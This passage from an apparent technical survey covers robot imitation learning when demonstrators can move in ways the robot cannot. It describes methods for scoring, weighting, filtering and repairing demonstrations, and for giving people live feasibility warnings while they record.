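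The method earned the highest average return in all 14 mixtures of demonstrators in which Qiu and colleagues retested the older scores. It was especially resistant to bad data. On Hopper, the dissimilar demonstrators first supplied as many demonstrations as the others, then 50 times as many. With that increase, plain GAIL's return fell by three quarters, while the new method's fell only from 3,259 to 2,890. On Walker2d, the new method earned between 1,629 and 2,077, while GAIL earned about 300.

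The HalfCheetah results are harder to interpret because the learner could in principle have reproduced every demonstration, so a pure feasibility score should have made no difference. Yet the new method's return was 115 to 1,045 higher than GAIL's in each of the four mixtures. The score must have reflected something besides feasibility, perhaps that demonstrations from agents with one very weak leg were worse or harder to learn from. That is useful, but it means a higher return doesn't prove that the feasibility score is more accurate.

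The user also has to choose the number of clusters. Using too few gave lower and more variable returns, but each additional cluster requires another round of GAIL training. Qiu and colleagues used five or ten and warn that hundreds or thousands might be impractical. They also assume that the demonstrations are optimal in the learner's environment, so the method does not correct for a demonstrator's slow joystick.

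### Aiming for states the learner can reach

In *To Follow or not to Follow*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2019) recorded a person sliding a block across a table, then glued an obstacle to the table where it blocked every recorded path. No demonstration could then be followed from start to finish, so selecting among whole demonstrations would not have helped. But most of each recording was still useful, because a robot arm could push the block around the obstacle and rejoin the path on the other side.

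Their method, selective imitation learning from observations (SILO), divides the work between two policies. A higher-level policy looks at the next five states in the demonstration and picks one as a target. A lower-level policy then moves the robot until the block is within about 2 centimeters of the target, and the higher-level policy picks again. If the last target was state i, the next is the state g that maximizes

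γ^(g − i − 1) × Q(o, g)

where o is what the robot currently observes and Q estimates the future reward from aiming for g. The discount factor γ is 0.99, which slightly favors the nearer of two equally promising targets.

The higher-level policy receives a reward of 1 for each target that the robot reaches. If the robot never reaches a target, the policy receives 0 and the episode ends, so it loses all later rewards if it chooses a target inside the obstacle. It therefore learns to skip infeasible states but otherwise follow the demonstration closely. Nobody has to write a reward for the task or label the infeasible states.

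Lee and colleagues compared SILO with a robot that always aimed for the next state and one that picked randomly from the next five. A trial succeeded if the robot reached the last state of a demonstration that it had not seen in training.

| Task | Always the next state | Random skips | SILO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing past an obstacle | 0% | 13% | 70% |
| Picking and placing with a shorter reach | 0% | 23% | 95% |
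| Assembling furniture | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Pushing past an obstacle, real arm | not tested | 10% | 25% |

The first three tasks were simulated. On the real arm, the success rates were five and two out of 20 trials, too few to show much. The arm had trained for only 12 hours and succeeded mainly when the path ended far from the obstacle.

In the picking task, the researchers knew how far the arm could reach, so they could determine why each attempt failed. The robot that always aimed for the next state failed 300 times. In 289 of these cases the target was out of reach, and in the other 11 the arm could have reached it but the lower-level policy had not learned how. Without the higher-level policy, the arm also learned to press the block into the table until it popped up, which briefly put the block at the height of the second recorded state without picking it up.

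SILO can only skip a gap that fits inside its window. With five states to choose from, it can skip at most four. When the researchers shortened the arm's reach so that it had to skip five to nine states, they widened the window to ten, and learning took about 2,000 steps longer. SILO also earns a reward for each recorded state it reaches, so the reward doesn't encourage it to leave out a detour that only the demonstrator needed.

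Skipping an expert's transition that the learner can't make leaves the learner to find its own way across the gap. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that instead searches the recorded states for another path, called a bridge. Excluding these transitions could leave nothing to learn from if the learner's actions were completely different from the expert's.

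### Weighting steps by the learner's own experience

In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues score each step without replaying the demonstration. Their method, EF-GAIfO, compares each demonstrated transition with what the robot has done so far in training. Everything the robot has done is feasible for it, so a demonstrated step that resembles its experience probably is too. Cao and colleagues scored whole demonstrations because an early mistake in a replay can make later steps look worse. EF-GAIfO avoids this problem because it doesn't use a replay.

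An autoencoder measures the resemblance. This is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Here the input is a transition (s, s′), and the network trains only on the robot's own transitions. It should rebuild familiar transitions accurately and unfamiliar ones poorly. For each dimension of the state, such as a position or an angle, EF-GAIfO takes the larger of the squared errors for s and s′. The average over all the dimensions is the reconstruction error e, and two thresholds convert it into a weight:

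f = (τ_high − e) / (τ_high − τ_low), clipped to lie between 0 and 1

With thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10, for example, an error of 0.04 gives a weight of 0.75, and any error above 0.10 gives a weight of 0.

The weight then enters the objective of GAIfO's discriminator, which in this version gives high values to the demonstrator's transitions:

max over D: E_demonstrator[f × log D(s, s′)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s, s′))]

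The robot's reward is still −log(1 − D), so the weight affects the robot only through the discriminator. Suppose a transition is equally common in the demonstrations and in the robot's behavior. With a weight of 1, an ideal discriminator outputs D = 0.5, and the robot's reward is 0.69. With a weight of 0.1, D falls to 0.09 and the reward to about 0.10. With a weight of 0, the robot gets no reward for imitating that step.

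Each round of training updates the policy, the autoencoder and the discriminator, so the weights change as the robot gains experience. Takebayashi and colleagues set the thresholds from a percentile of the reconstruction errors on the demonstrations and gradually raise that percentile, which lets in more of the demonstrated steps.

The first two experiments used the speed-limited point mentioned earlier, which had to travel 8 meters. Exceeding the limit ended the episode in failure. In one experiment, ten slow and ten fast demonstrations followed nearly the same path, and only the slow ones respected the limit. In the other, the demonstrations followed five paths, two of which were feasible. Each method was trained with 20 random seeds and tested for ten episodes per seed. The comparison methods were plain GAIfO and WGAIfO, which learns to weight demonstrations by their quality but ignores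 feasibility.

| Success rate | EF-GAIfO | WGAIfO | GAIfO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, mixed speeds | 90% | 20% | 15% |
| Point, mixed paths | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| Simulated quadruped, random targets | 86% | 26% | 35% |
| Real quadruped, all targets | 75% | 15% | 15% |

The 200 test episodes for each result on the point are less independent than they seem. EF-GAIfO's 90 percent success rate has a standard deviation of 30 points between seeds, which is only possible if 18 seeds always succeeded and two always failed. By the same reasoning, plain GAIfO always succeeded with three seeds in that experiment and always failed with the other 17, so the difference between the two methods is still large.

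The reason for it is less clear. At the end of the mixed-path experiment, EF-GAIfO gave feasible demonstrations an average weight of 0.72 and infeasible ones 0.07, a ratio of about ten. WGAIfO gave them 0.30 and 0.001, a ratio of about 300, but succeeded only a fifth as often. After 100 rounds of training, the ratio had been about 43 for both methods. The average weights therefore do not explain the difference in success. The methods may have differed in which parts of a path they weighted most heavily, which the averages would not show.

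In the quadruped experiments, a Unitree Go2 robot had to walk to an object and pick it up with a gripper. A person recorded 30 demonstrations of about ten seconds each by moving a device, without using the robot, and deliberately included fast reaches and steep tilts that the robot might not manage. A ready-made controller handled the walking, while the learned policy chose the speed, turning, body tilt and gripper state. EF-GAIfO gradually lowered the weights of the steep tilts. Robots trained with WGAIfO often tilted so far that the gripper hit the ground and could not close, while those trained with GAIfO tended to misalign the gripper with the object.

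On the real robot, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, while each of the other methods succeeded in six. This is good evidence that its weights help with human recordings. Takebayashi and colleagues did not compare it with the tracking score, the clustering method or SILO, so it is unknown whether it works better than other ways of handling feasibility.

Weighting single steps also does not guarantee that the remaining steps connect. If the middle of a demonstration has no weight, the robot earns rewards for the beginning and the end but gets no guidance on how to get from one to the other. SILO at least gives the robot a target after the gap. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), which concerns recordings made with a hand-mounted device, drops the whole episode if its low-feasibility steps continue for too long.

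### Untried and impossible steps

A step may be missing from the robot's experience because the robot cannot do it or because it has not tried it. The autoencoder is likely to reconstruct both kinds of step badly, so both get low weights. The weights also influence what the robot tries next. If a demonstrated step has a weight of 0, the robot gets no reward for imitating it and may never attempt it, in which case the weight stays at 0.

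Steps close to what the robot already does can escape this circle. In the experiments with the point, high weights first appeared on a small part of the demonstrations and later spread along the feasible ones. A robot that has learned the first half of a path will find the beginning of the second half by chance if its movements vary a little. This works less well for a movement that succeeds only when it is complete, such as a quadruped's jump over a ditch, which the robot can't learn gradually by first landing halfway across.

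The rising thresholds help because they depend on how the demonstrated steps compare with one another. If τ_high is at the 30th percentile of the errors, the 30 percent of steps that the autoencoder rebuilds best get some weight, however large their errors, so even an inexperienced robot has something to imitate. Raising the percentile to 60 gives weight to steps that had none, which gives the robot a reason to try them.

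However, the schedule raises the thresholds as training goes on, whether or not the robot has tried the excluded steps and failed. The percentile should stop rising at about the share of demonstrated steps that are feasible. That share was about half in the mixed-speed experiment, but nobody knows it for a new set of human recordings. Stopping too early would exclude feasible steps that are hard to learn, and stopping too late would include infeasible ones. The weights of infeasible demonstrations rose during training with mixed paths, as they did with mixed speeds, but only from 0.004 to 0.07.

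The same confusion can arise when there are several feasible paths. A robot that settles on one of two good paths gains little experience of the other, so the other looks less feasible than it is. This may be why feasible demonstrations scored an average of only 0.72 at the end of the mixed-path experiment, compared with 0.92 when all the demonstrations shared a path. EF-GAIfO doesn't cluster demonstrations, so it doesn't test each path separately.

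An autoencoder can also make the opposite mistake and accurately rebuild something impossible. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder can perfectly rebuild points arbitrarily far from its training data, and reports similar failures in nonlinear ones. In its simplest example, all the training points lie on a diagonal line, and the network still perfectly rebuilds points far beyond the end of the data. EF-GAIfO might likewise give a high weight to a faster version of a familiar movement, though the fast demonstrations in the mixed-speed experiment mostly got low weights. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) notes that autoencoders can also accurately rebuild points in the gaps between groups of training points. A robot that has passed an obstacle on both sides might therefore give a high weight to a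 step straight through it.

Deliberate attempts would give better evidence of what the robot can do. SILO collects some of this evidence when its lower-level policy practices reaching chosen states. It also uses hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful one at reaching wherever the robot ended up. At the start of training, the robot reaches none of its targets and the higher-level policy gets no reward, but the lower-level policy can still learn from these relabeled attempts. The robot can then become able to reach states that it had missed only for lack of skill.

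Agents that choose their own goals for exploration face a similar problem. *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (2023) calls a goal implausible if the agent probably can't achieve it "either ever or given the current data distribution", so the term covers both impossible goals and untried ones. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) measures reachability and novelty separately. It scores a goal by V/n, where V is high if the agent can reach the goal quickly and n counts the agent's visits to similar states. An unreachable goal has a true V of 0, so novelty can't raise its score. But the agent chooses only among states it has already visited, which excludes demonstrated states that a robot has never reached.

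In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) judge goals by whether practice helps. Success rates start near zero for both impossible goals and unlearned ones, but only those for unlearned goals can improve. Their agent, a small language model in a text-based world, predicts its current success rate for every goal and compares this with its earlier prediction. It mostly practices goals where the two differ, but chooses at random at least a fifth of the time so that it can return to goals that once seemed impossible. Although 80 percent of the goals were impossible, it succeeded at least 90 percent of the time in every category of achievable goals. It still classified a few of the hardest achievable goals as impossible, probably because it had not fully mastered them. Training took 500,000 episodes, far more than a physical robot could attempt.

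Real robots can gather a smaller amount of such evidence. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) train a robot on all the demonstrations, let it attempt the task, and train a classifier to separate its successes from its failures. They then use the classifier to remove demonstrations of unreliable strategies, which raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points. The method requires someone or something to judge each attempt. It can also discard a strategy that the robot is capable of but failed at because few demonstrations showed it.

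The lessons a robot learns from its attempts may also apply only in the surroundings where it made them. EF-GAIfO mainly estimates whether a body can make a movement, and Takebayashi and colleagues note that terrain, obstacles and the placement of objects matter too. A robot that has often walked straight ahead on an open floor would give a forward step a high weight even in front of a wall, unless its state description included the wall.

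## Warning people while they record demonstrations

The methods described so far start from finished recordings. If the robot can't reproduce what a person did, the engineer can only discard the recording, give it less weight or look for a way to work around the difference in abilities. The alternative is to check each movement against the robot's abilities during recording, while the person can still do it differently.

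Warnings during recording suit demonstrations that people record without a robot. The person holds or wears a gripper shaped like the robot's and does the task with it, while sensors track its position. Recording is quick, but nothing stops the person from reaching farther or moving faster than the robot can. Many teams filter out such demonstrations afterwards. In one example, *Spatial-UMI-Dream* (November 2026) replays a folding demonstration on a simulated robot, finds a frame that breaks the robot's limits, and drops the whole episode.

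### A virtual robot that follows the hand

*ARCap* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an early system for live warnings. The demonstrator wears a headset and sees a virtual robot that follows their hand within the real robot's joint and speed limits. If they move too fast, the virtual robot falls behind and a frame in their view blinks yellow. If the virtual robot hits something in the room, a controller on their glove vibrates. Twenty people tried the system, and the robot's success rate in replaying their recordings was over 40 percent higher than with an older system that gave no feedback. A policy trained on first-time users' recordings succeeded in 60 percent of trials, while one trained on their recordings from the older system always failed.

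*ARMADA* (Nechyporenko, Hoque and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger effect. Fifteen people demonstrated three tasks with their bare hands, and average replay success rose from 1.3 percent without a virtual robot to 71.1 percent with one. However, the instructions also changed, from letting people move naturally to having them make the virtual robot do the task. In a third round, the researchers hid the robot again but asked people to keep controlling it by guesswork. Success averaged 33 percent, so instructions and practice probably account for a good part of the gain.

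The newest of these systems, *RUMI* (Avdiu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), combines a display of a virtual robot with a handheld gripper. Five people with little experience made 50 recordings with the display and 50 without. The display cut the number of recordings that exceeded a joint limit from 16 to 3, and those that exceeded a joint speed limit from 29 to 11. It also helped people start from a consistent pose, which may explain some of the improvement.

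### Scoring each step with learned models

A headset display leaves people to judge how well the robot is keeping up. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface*, Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2025) instead scored the feasibility of every step and used the scores both to advise the demonstrator and to train the robot. Their method, feasibility-aware behavior cloning from observation (FABCO), builds on behavior cloning from observation (BCO). BCO uses an inverse dynamics model to fill in the actions missing from a recording, then learns to imitate them.

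FABCO first needs data from the robot. In the experiment, a robot arm followed 2,500 random paths through its workspace, which took about two and a half hours. The researchers used this data to train an inverse dynamics model and a forward dynamics model, which predicts the gripper's next pose (its position and orientation) from its current pose and a command.

To score a demonstrated step from pose p to pose p′, the inverse model estimates a command, and the forward model predicts the pose p̂ that the robot would reach with it. The feasibility score is

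w = exp(−|p̂ − p′| / 2σ²)

If the person moved too fast, the predicted robot should fall short of p′ and the score should drop. The experiment set σ to 0.15, which gives a score of 0.80 for an error of 0.01 and 0.11 for an error of 0.1.

This assumes that the robot could reach the pose where the step begins, as did the single-step test that Cao and colleagues rejected. The networks have no training data from outside the workspace, and their errors there may not be large.

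After each demonstration, a screen shows the path in colors that depend on the score, and the person decides what to change next time. The robot then learns from all the demonstrations by minimizing

Σ w × |a − π(s)|

where a is the command from the inverse model and π(s) is the policy's own choice in the same state. A step with a score of 0.1 counts a tenth as much as a perfectly feasible one.

Takahashi and colleagues tested this on a robot that had to put a pipette into a vial with a 20-millimeter opening. Four people each made 50 demonstrations with the colored display and 50 without it. They knew the robot's range and speed in both cases, so the experiment measured what the display added to a verbal briefing. The table shows success rates over 30 trials per policy, with averages in the last row.

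| Participant | Feedback and weighting | Feedback only | Weighting only | Neither (BCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 53% |
| 2 | 97% | 97% | 100% | 87% |
| 3 | 93% | 90% | 67% | 27% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% | 27% | 20% |
| Average | 93% | 85% | 63% | 47% |

Feedback alone raised the average by 38 points, and weighting alone raised it by 16. Weighting can only choose among the steps a person recorded, whereas feedback changes what they record. Once people had feedback, adding weighting made a large difference only for participant 4. Participant 2 did well in every condition, perhaps because they already moved in a way that suited the robot.

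Feasibility rose over the 50 demonstrations when participants had feedback but stayed low and variable when they did not, so practice alone does not explain the difference. Participants reported slightly but not significantly more mental demand and effort with the display, and felt they had performed much better. The study had only four participants, so the size of the benefit for a new demonstrator is uncertain.

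### Vibration during the movement

The colored display appears after the movement is over. In the follow-up, *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, the same researchers put two motors in the handle that vibrate during an infeasible movement. They also replaced the graded training weights with two cutoffs. They exclude any step that scores below 0.7 from training, and they exclude the whole episode if ten or more such steps occur in a row.

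The score is now an average over six components, three for position and three for orientation. A step that scores 0 on one component and 1 on the other five averages 0.83, so it stays in the training data even though the robot can't perform it. The vibration motors use a different cutoff. According to the published formula, they start only when the score falls to 0.3 or below, so a person may feel nothing during a step that training will later ignore.

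Fifteen people took part, five for each type of feedback. In one task they moved a peg past an obstacle and into a vial without leaving the robot's workspace. In the other they traced a circle for five laps, where the main risk was going too fast. The robot's success rates were as follows.

| Task | Vibration and display | Vibration | Display | No feedback or weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 90% | 66% | 78% | 0% |
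| Circle tracing | 88% | 80% | 60% | 27% |

Vibration helped more on the circle task, where people could slow down as soon as they felt it, while the display helped more on the peg task, where they had to plan a different path. On the peg task, people with vibration alone made more feasible movements than the others, but their movements varied more from one demonstration to the next, which probably made the demonstrations harder to learn from. Vibration alone raised effort and frustration on the circle task, yet most people who had both kinds of feedback preferred the vibration.

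Everyone first recorded demonstrations without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The cutoffs contributed little to it when there was plenty of data. With all the demonstrations from the people who had both kinds of feedback, the robot succeeded 88 percent of the time on each task even without the cutoffs. With only the first half of the demonstrations, the cutoffs raised success from 32 to 76 percent on the peg and from 36 to 64 percent on the circle. People were still adjusting during the early recordings, so there was more to remove.

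### Checking limits on a phone

Learning the dynamics takes hours of robot time, and a model that learns from the robot's own practice may confuse an untried movement with an impossible one. In March 2026, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FeasibleCap*, avoided this by calculating feasibility from a standard file that describes the robot's joints, dimensions and limits. An iPhone on a handheld gripper tracks the gripper's pose and checks three conditions 60 times a second:

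- some set of joint angles puts the robot's gripper in that pose
- no joint would have to turn faster than its limit
- the robot's parts would not collide with one another

A virtual arm on the phone's screen is green when there is no problem. It turns yellow and the phone vibrates intermittently when a joint passes 80 percent of its speed limit or the arm nears a pose where it loses freedom of movement. The arm turns red and the phone vibrates continuously when a movement breaks a condition.

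Yin and colleagues collected ten recordings of each task with guidance and ten without, then replayed each once on a Realman RM75 arm. Ten guided and eight unguided recordings succeeded at putting a block in a bin. Six guided and two unguided recordings succeeded at tossing the block into a more distant bin. If guidance had no effect on tossing, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so the tossing result is weak evidence by itself, though it agrees with the other studies. The researchers did not train a policy on the recordings.

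The four failures with guidance show a limit of live warnings. A toss needs a flick of the wrist at release, which pushes a joint over its speed limit for one or two frames. A person can't react to a warning in a thirtieth of a second, and slowing the flick might spoil the throw.

In the pick-and-place task, guidance cut the infeasible frames from an average of 83 percent to 14 percent, but people may have changed many movements that did not need to change. Eight of ten replays succeeded without guidance, so the arm could apparently do the task despite most of the violations. During replay, the arm had its own speed limits, and it began each path from wherever its gripper was, not from the position the phone had assumed.

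Guidance for one robot might also make the recordings less useful for another. In a test on the RM75, recordings made with guidance for that arm succeeded in eight of ten replays, and recordings made with guidance for a Franka Panda succeeded in seven. The RM75 recordings also succeeded in eight of ten replays on a simulated Panda. But the two arms are similar, with seven joints each, and a substantial loss could easily go undetected in ten replays. The test also didn't compare guided and unguided recordings on the second robot, or include a robot clearly more capable than the one the guidance was for.

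### What people stop demonstrating

These warnings all work by making people adopt the robot's limits. In *RUMI*, people moved more slowly when they could see the virtual robot. In the circle task, they slowed to within the robot's speed limit. People can keep this habit after the warnings stop. In *ARMADA*, people's recordings still suited the robot better after the virtual arm had disappeared.

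Adapting a demonstration to the target robot usually helps that robot, but a later robot may be faster or have better hands. Chen, Wang and colleagues mention a person who turns an object around with their fingers. If the target robot has a simple gripper, the virtual robot's attempt looks wrong, and the person learns to put the object down and pick it up again or to turn the whole wrist. A robot with fingers could have learned the original movement, but the recording doesn't contain it. For teaching that robot, the person has become a constrained demonstrator, much like someone steering an arm with a joystick.

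Filtering afterwards avoids this drawback if somebody keeps the rejected recordings. *HandUMI* (2026) recorded 641 towel-folding episodes without a robot and dropped 79 because they would have made one model of arm, the PiPER, swing a base joint too far. When it tested those 79 on six other arms in simulation, each arm could follow between 64 and all 79 of them. If a live warning had steered people away from those movements, the recordings would not exist for other arms to use. *FeasibleCap* stores its raw recordings unaltered alongside the feasibility results, but people have already adapted their movements to the warnings by the time the phone records them.

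In *Human Demonstrations as Post-Training Data for Any Robot Body*, Kallakuri (2026) proposes recording how the object moved instead of how the hand moved, so that the data stays reusable. A separate log stores whether each robot succeeded, failed or refused. The recording itself never changes, so engineers can test a new robot on old demonstrations. In simulation, eight robots made 157 attempts, and 31 percent passed. A robot's description predicted its results barely better than guessing, which is a reason to keep recordings that look useless today. The approach requires rigid objects, so it would not work for the towels. Nobody has yet trained a policy on the data.

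None of these studies measured how much a more capable robot loses when it learns from guided recordings. The loss is probably small for placing a block in a bin, where the main difference is a slower path, and larger for tasks in which the robot's limits force people to use another method. Some live guidance does not cause this loss. *EgoGuide* (2026) steers people toward situations missing from the data, and on one sorting task it reached similar success with half as many demonstrations.

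A team that wants both kinds of data could ask people to do the task naturally a few times before turning the warnings on, as the multimodal study did for its comparison. The team could also store which robot's limits the warnings enforced, so that a later learner can take into account that a slow movement may have been the fastest one the person could make without setting off the vibration.

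## Filtering, repairing and partly using human motion data

Live warnings can only improve new recordings. Much of the human movement that robots could learn from has already been recorded, and the people in those recordings moved without any robot in mind. AMASS, a motion capture archive that many researchers use to train humanoid robots, contains about 40 hours of movement, and online video contains far more. When a robot can't copy a movement exactly, engineers can discard it, alter it until the robot can perform it, or train the robot on only part of it.

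### Discarding what a simulated robot cannot follow

A humanoid usually learns from human motion data in two stages. Retargeting converts the person's movement into a reference motion for the robot's body, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy to track it.

In *Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation*, He, Luo and colleagues (2024) used this approach to make a Unitree H1 humanoid copy a person in front of a camera. They began with about 13,000 sequences from the AMASS archive, which describes each person with SMPL, a standard model that builds a 3D body from a set of numbers for shape and pose. They adjusted the shape until 12 of the model's joints lined up with the robot's, then searched for robot poses that put those joints where the reshaped person's would be. Without the shape adjustment, the robot turned its feet inward and became unstable, because its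 feet are unusually far apart. Simple rules removed unsafe motions such as sitting on the ground, which left about 10,000 sequences.

Many of these motions were still impossible for the H1, such as cartwheels and steps wider than its legs are long. To find them, He and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to imitate all 10,000 sequences. They gave this policy privileged information about the exact position, orientation and speed of every part of the robot, which a real robot cannot measure well. They also left out domain randomization, the usual practice of varying friction, mass and other properties during training so that a policy will cope with a real robot. These choices made the policy unsuitable for a real H1, but it should have tracked motions better than any policy that was suitable. The researchers removed the motions it still failed to follow. This "sim-to-data" step left about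 8,500 sequences, on which they trained the policy for the real robot.

The step shares the logic of the feasibility MDP, but its imitator sees the next frame of the motion it has to follow. It can therefore learn two motions that start from the same pose and then diverge, which the feasibility MDP has trouble with. As with the earlier scores, a failure may come from the training rather than the body, so the imitator is not quite the upper bound that He and colleagues take it to be. One network had to learn 10,000 motions, and it may have learned rare ones poorly even though it practiced more on those it failed. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *PHUMA* that such a filter can reject feasible motions that are unlike the ones its policy trained on.

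Later pipelines changed when the check happens and what it relies on. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used motions from video and checked them on a simulated human body before retargeting. This catches errors in reconstructing 3D movement from video, but the robot may still be unable to perform a motion that passes. In *EGM* (2025), people first chose 674 good motions by hand, which gave four hours of data. A policy trained on these then screened a much larger collection, and 10,393 motions passed, totaling about 27 hours. The researchers still preferred the small set for training, because failed retargeting had left poor motions in the large one.

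How much a filter removes depends on how people made the recordings. In *HiFi-UMI* (2026), 98 percent of the reconstructed manipulation recordings passed a simulated replay on the target robot, compared with 85 percent of the retargeted sequences for the H1. A robot-style gripper imposes some of the robot's limits on the person during recording, whereas people in a motion capture studio can make movements that the robot may be unable to copy, such as cartwheels.

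### Which violations do harm

In *LIMMT*, Guan, Qi and colleagues (2026) judged motions by physical measurements instead of by whether a policy could follow them. They replayed each motion on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid and subtracted weighted penalties from a starting score of 100 for six faults: floating above the ground, sinking into it, sliding feet, excessive joint speeds, collisions between the robot's own parts, and jerky movement. They kept motions that scored at least 90. From those, they picked a small set that was as varied as possible, with a slight preference for energetic movement. The table shows how often two tracking methods, Any2Track and TWIST2, completed unseen motions after training on each set.

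| Training data | Any2Track | TWIST2 |
|---|---|---|
| All of AMASS | 94.2% | 82.5% |
| Physics filter only | 95.4% | 84.3% |
| Filter, then a varied 10% | 95.9% | 86.8% |
| Filter, then a varied 3% | 95.6% | 86.1% |
| Random 3% | 83.8% | 64.9% |

The physics filter alone added between one and two points, little more than the usual variation between training runs. It mattered more when the training set was small. Any2Track's success fell to 91.1 percent when a varied 3 percent of the data was selected without the filter, because selecting for variety tends to pick out broken recordings.

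To set the penalties, Guan and colleagues ranked the motions on one criterion at a time, removed the worst tenth and retrained the policy. Removing the motions that floated most raised their performance measure by 2.6. Removing those with the most excessive joint speeds lowered it by 2.8, and removing those with the most self-collisions lowered it by 3.0. Floating usually means the recording is wrong or an object is missing, such as the chair under a seated person. Excessive joint speed often comes from a real, vigorous movement, and a robot that can't match the speed may still learn balance and timing from the attempt. Their pipeline still discards motions that exceed the joint speed limits by more than a small margin.

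The motions with the best physical scores weren't the most useful either. Policies trained on the top-scoring tenth completed 94.6 percent of the test motions, while those trained on the seventh tenth completed 96.3 percent. Only policies trained on the lowest-scoring tenth did clearly worse, at 92.2 percent. Guan and colleagues suggest that near-perfect scores often go to slow or static motions. If so, weighting demonstrations in proportion to their feasibility, as is done with the replay and tracking scores, could favor those motions.

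### Repairing poses with physical penalties

Some movements break the robot's limits only because of how software translated them. GMR, a common retargeting method described in *Retargeting Matters* (2025), matches the person's pose one frame at a time. Lee and colleagues instead optimize a whole sequence and penalize motion that breaks physical constraints.

Lee and colleagues started with Humanoid-X, 231 hours of movement that other researchers had extracted mostly from internet video. Software that extracts movement from video often misjudges where a person is, so people float or sink into the floor. To correct this, Lee and colleagues first estimated floor height by a majority vote over foot positions. They then cut the recordings into four-second clips, so that one bad moment would not force them to discard a whole recording, and removed clips that were jerky, off balance or without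 proper foot contact. This left 62 hours, and adding some motion capture and videos of their own brought the total to 73.

Their repair method, PhySINK, searches for robot motions that minimize

```
difference from the person's pose
  + w₁ × [joint angles and speeds beyond 98% of the robot's limits]
  + w₂ × [c × (height of the foot)²]
  + w₃ × [c × horizontal speed of the foot]
```

where c is high when the foot should be touching the ground. If a joint can turn up to 2 radians, an angle of 1.9 costs nothing and one of 2.1 costs 0.14, the excess over 1.96. The last two terms stop a standing foot from floating, sinking or sliding, but leave a foot in mid-step free to move.

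The next table shows the share of frames that met each standard on the G1. SINK is the same method without the three penalties. A pose counts as faithful if the joints are within 10 centimeters of their target positions and the body parts are within 10 degrees of their target orientations.

| Method | Faithful pose | Within joint limits | Not floating | Not sinking | Not sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
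| GMR | 56% | 82% | 15% | 100% | 68% |
| SINK | 95% | 96% | 96% | 15% | 55% |
| PhySINK | 95% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |

By this measure, the repair did not reduce fidelity, and it had a modest effect on learning. Lee and colleagues retargeted the same AMASS motions with each method and trained a tracking policy on each version. On 504 newly recorded videos, the policy trained on GMR's output succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for SINK and 73 percent for PhySINK.

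Filtering had a much larger effect. With plain SINK retargeting in both cases, cutting the video data from 231 hours to 62 raised success on the new videos from 39 to 80 percent. The complete dataset, with more data and PhySINK, reached 83 percent. These results don't show that filtering is generally better than repair, because the two effects come from different sources: AMASS is clean and internet video is not. But they suggest removing badly corrupted recordings before trying to improve the rest.

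On a real G1, a policy trained on the complete dataset had an average joint error of 34 millimeters over 24 motions, compared with 41 for one trained on AMASS. Lee and colleagues did not test the Humanoid-X policy on the robot, because it fell about three times as often in simulation and might have caused damage.

### Repairing motions by performing them in simulation

Physical penalties on a pose can't guarantee that a robot's motors and balance will allow the movement. *Make Tracking Easy* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore had simulated robots perform the motions and used their movements as the corrected version.

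They also wanted to fix a mathematical problem with retargeting by optimization, which looks for the pose with the lowest error. The error can have several local minima, and a search that starts near the wrong one stays there. In one recording of a person raising and lowering an arm, the robot's shoulder in GMR's output stuck near its joint limit for 0.4 seconds, then jumped by about 1.5 radians within 0.2 seconds.

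Neural motion retargeting (NMR) first applies PHUMA's filter, retargets the motions with GMR, and drops those with impossible joint speeds, frequent self-collisions or floating feet. It then groups similar motions and trains a separate policy for each group, because it is hard to train one policy to track them all. Running these policies in simulation produced about 30,000 pairs of a human motion and a physically possible robot motion. A neural network then learns to translate human motion into robot motion, training first on a roughly ten times larger set of ordinary retargeted motions and then on these pairs. The network processes the whole sequence at once, so it can smooth out a bad frame using the frames around it.

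| Measure | GMR | PHUMA's method | NMR without the simulated pairs | NMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a sudden joint jump | 56 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Frames with self-collision | 1.9% | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Frames near a joint limit | 43% | 21% | 39% | 17% |
| Motions tracked successfully | 74 of 92 | 76 of 92 | not reported | 82 of 92 |

The third measure, which the paper calls "joint limit violations", counts frames in which a joint comes within 0.05 radians of its limit, although coming that close is allowed. The improvement in tracking is also uncertain, because it comes almost entirely from short motions, where NMR succeeded on 31 of 33 and the other methods on 25 and 26.

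Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RoboForge*, give the main argument for repair over filtering. Robots can often learn the most from the motions that are hardest to capture cleanly, such as flips, and a filter removes those. Their system repairs a motion in three stages. First, a generative model finds damaged segments of the human recording and regenerates only those. After retargeting, a second stage corrects the feet and self-collisions. A third stage tries many slightly different sequences of motor commands in simulation, keeps the best, and repeats the search with smaller changes. The resulting motion becomes the new reference.

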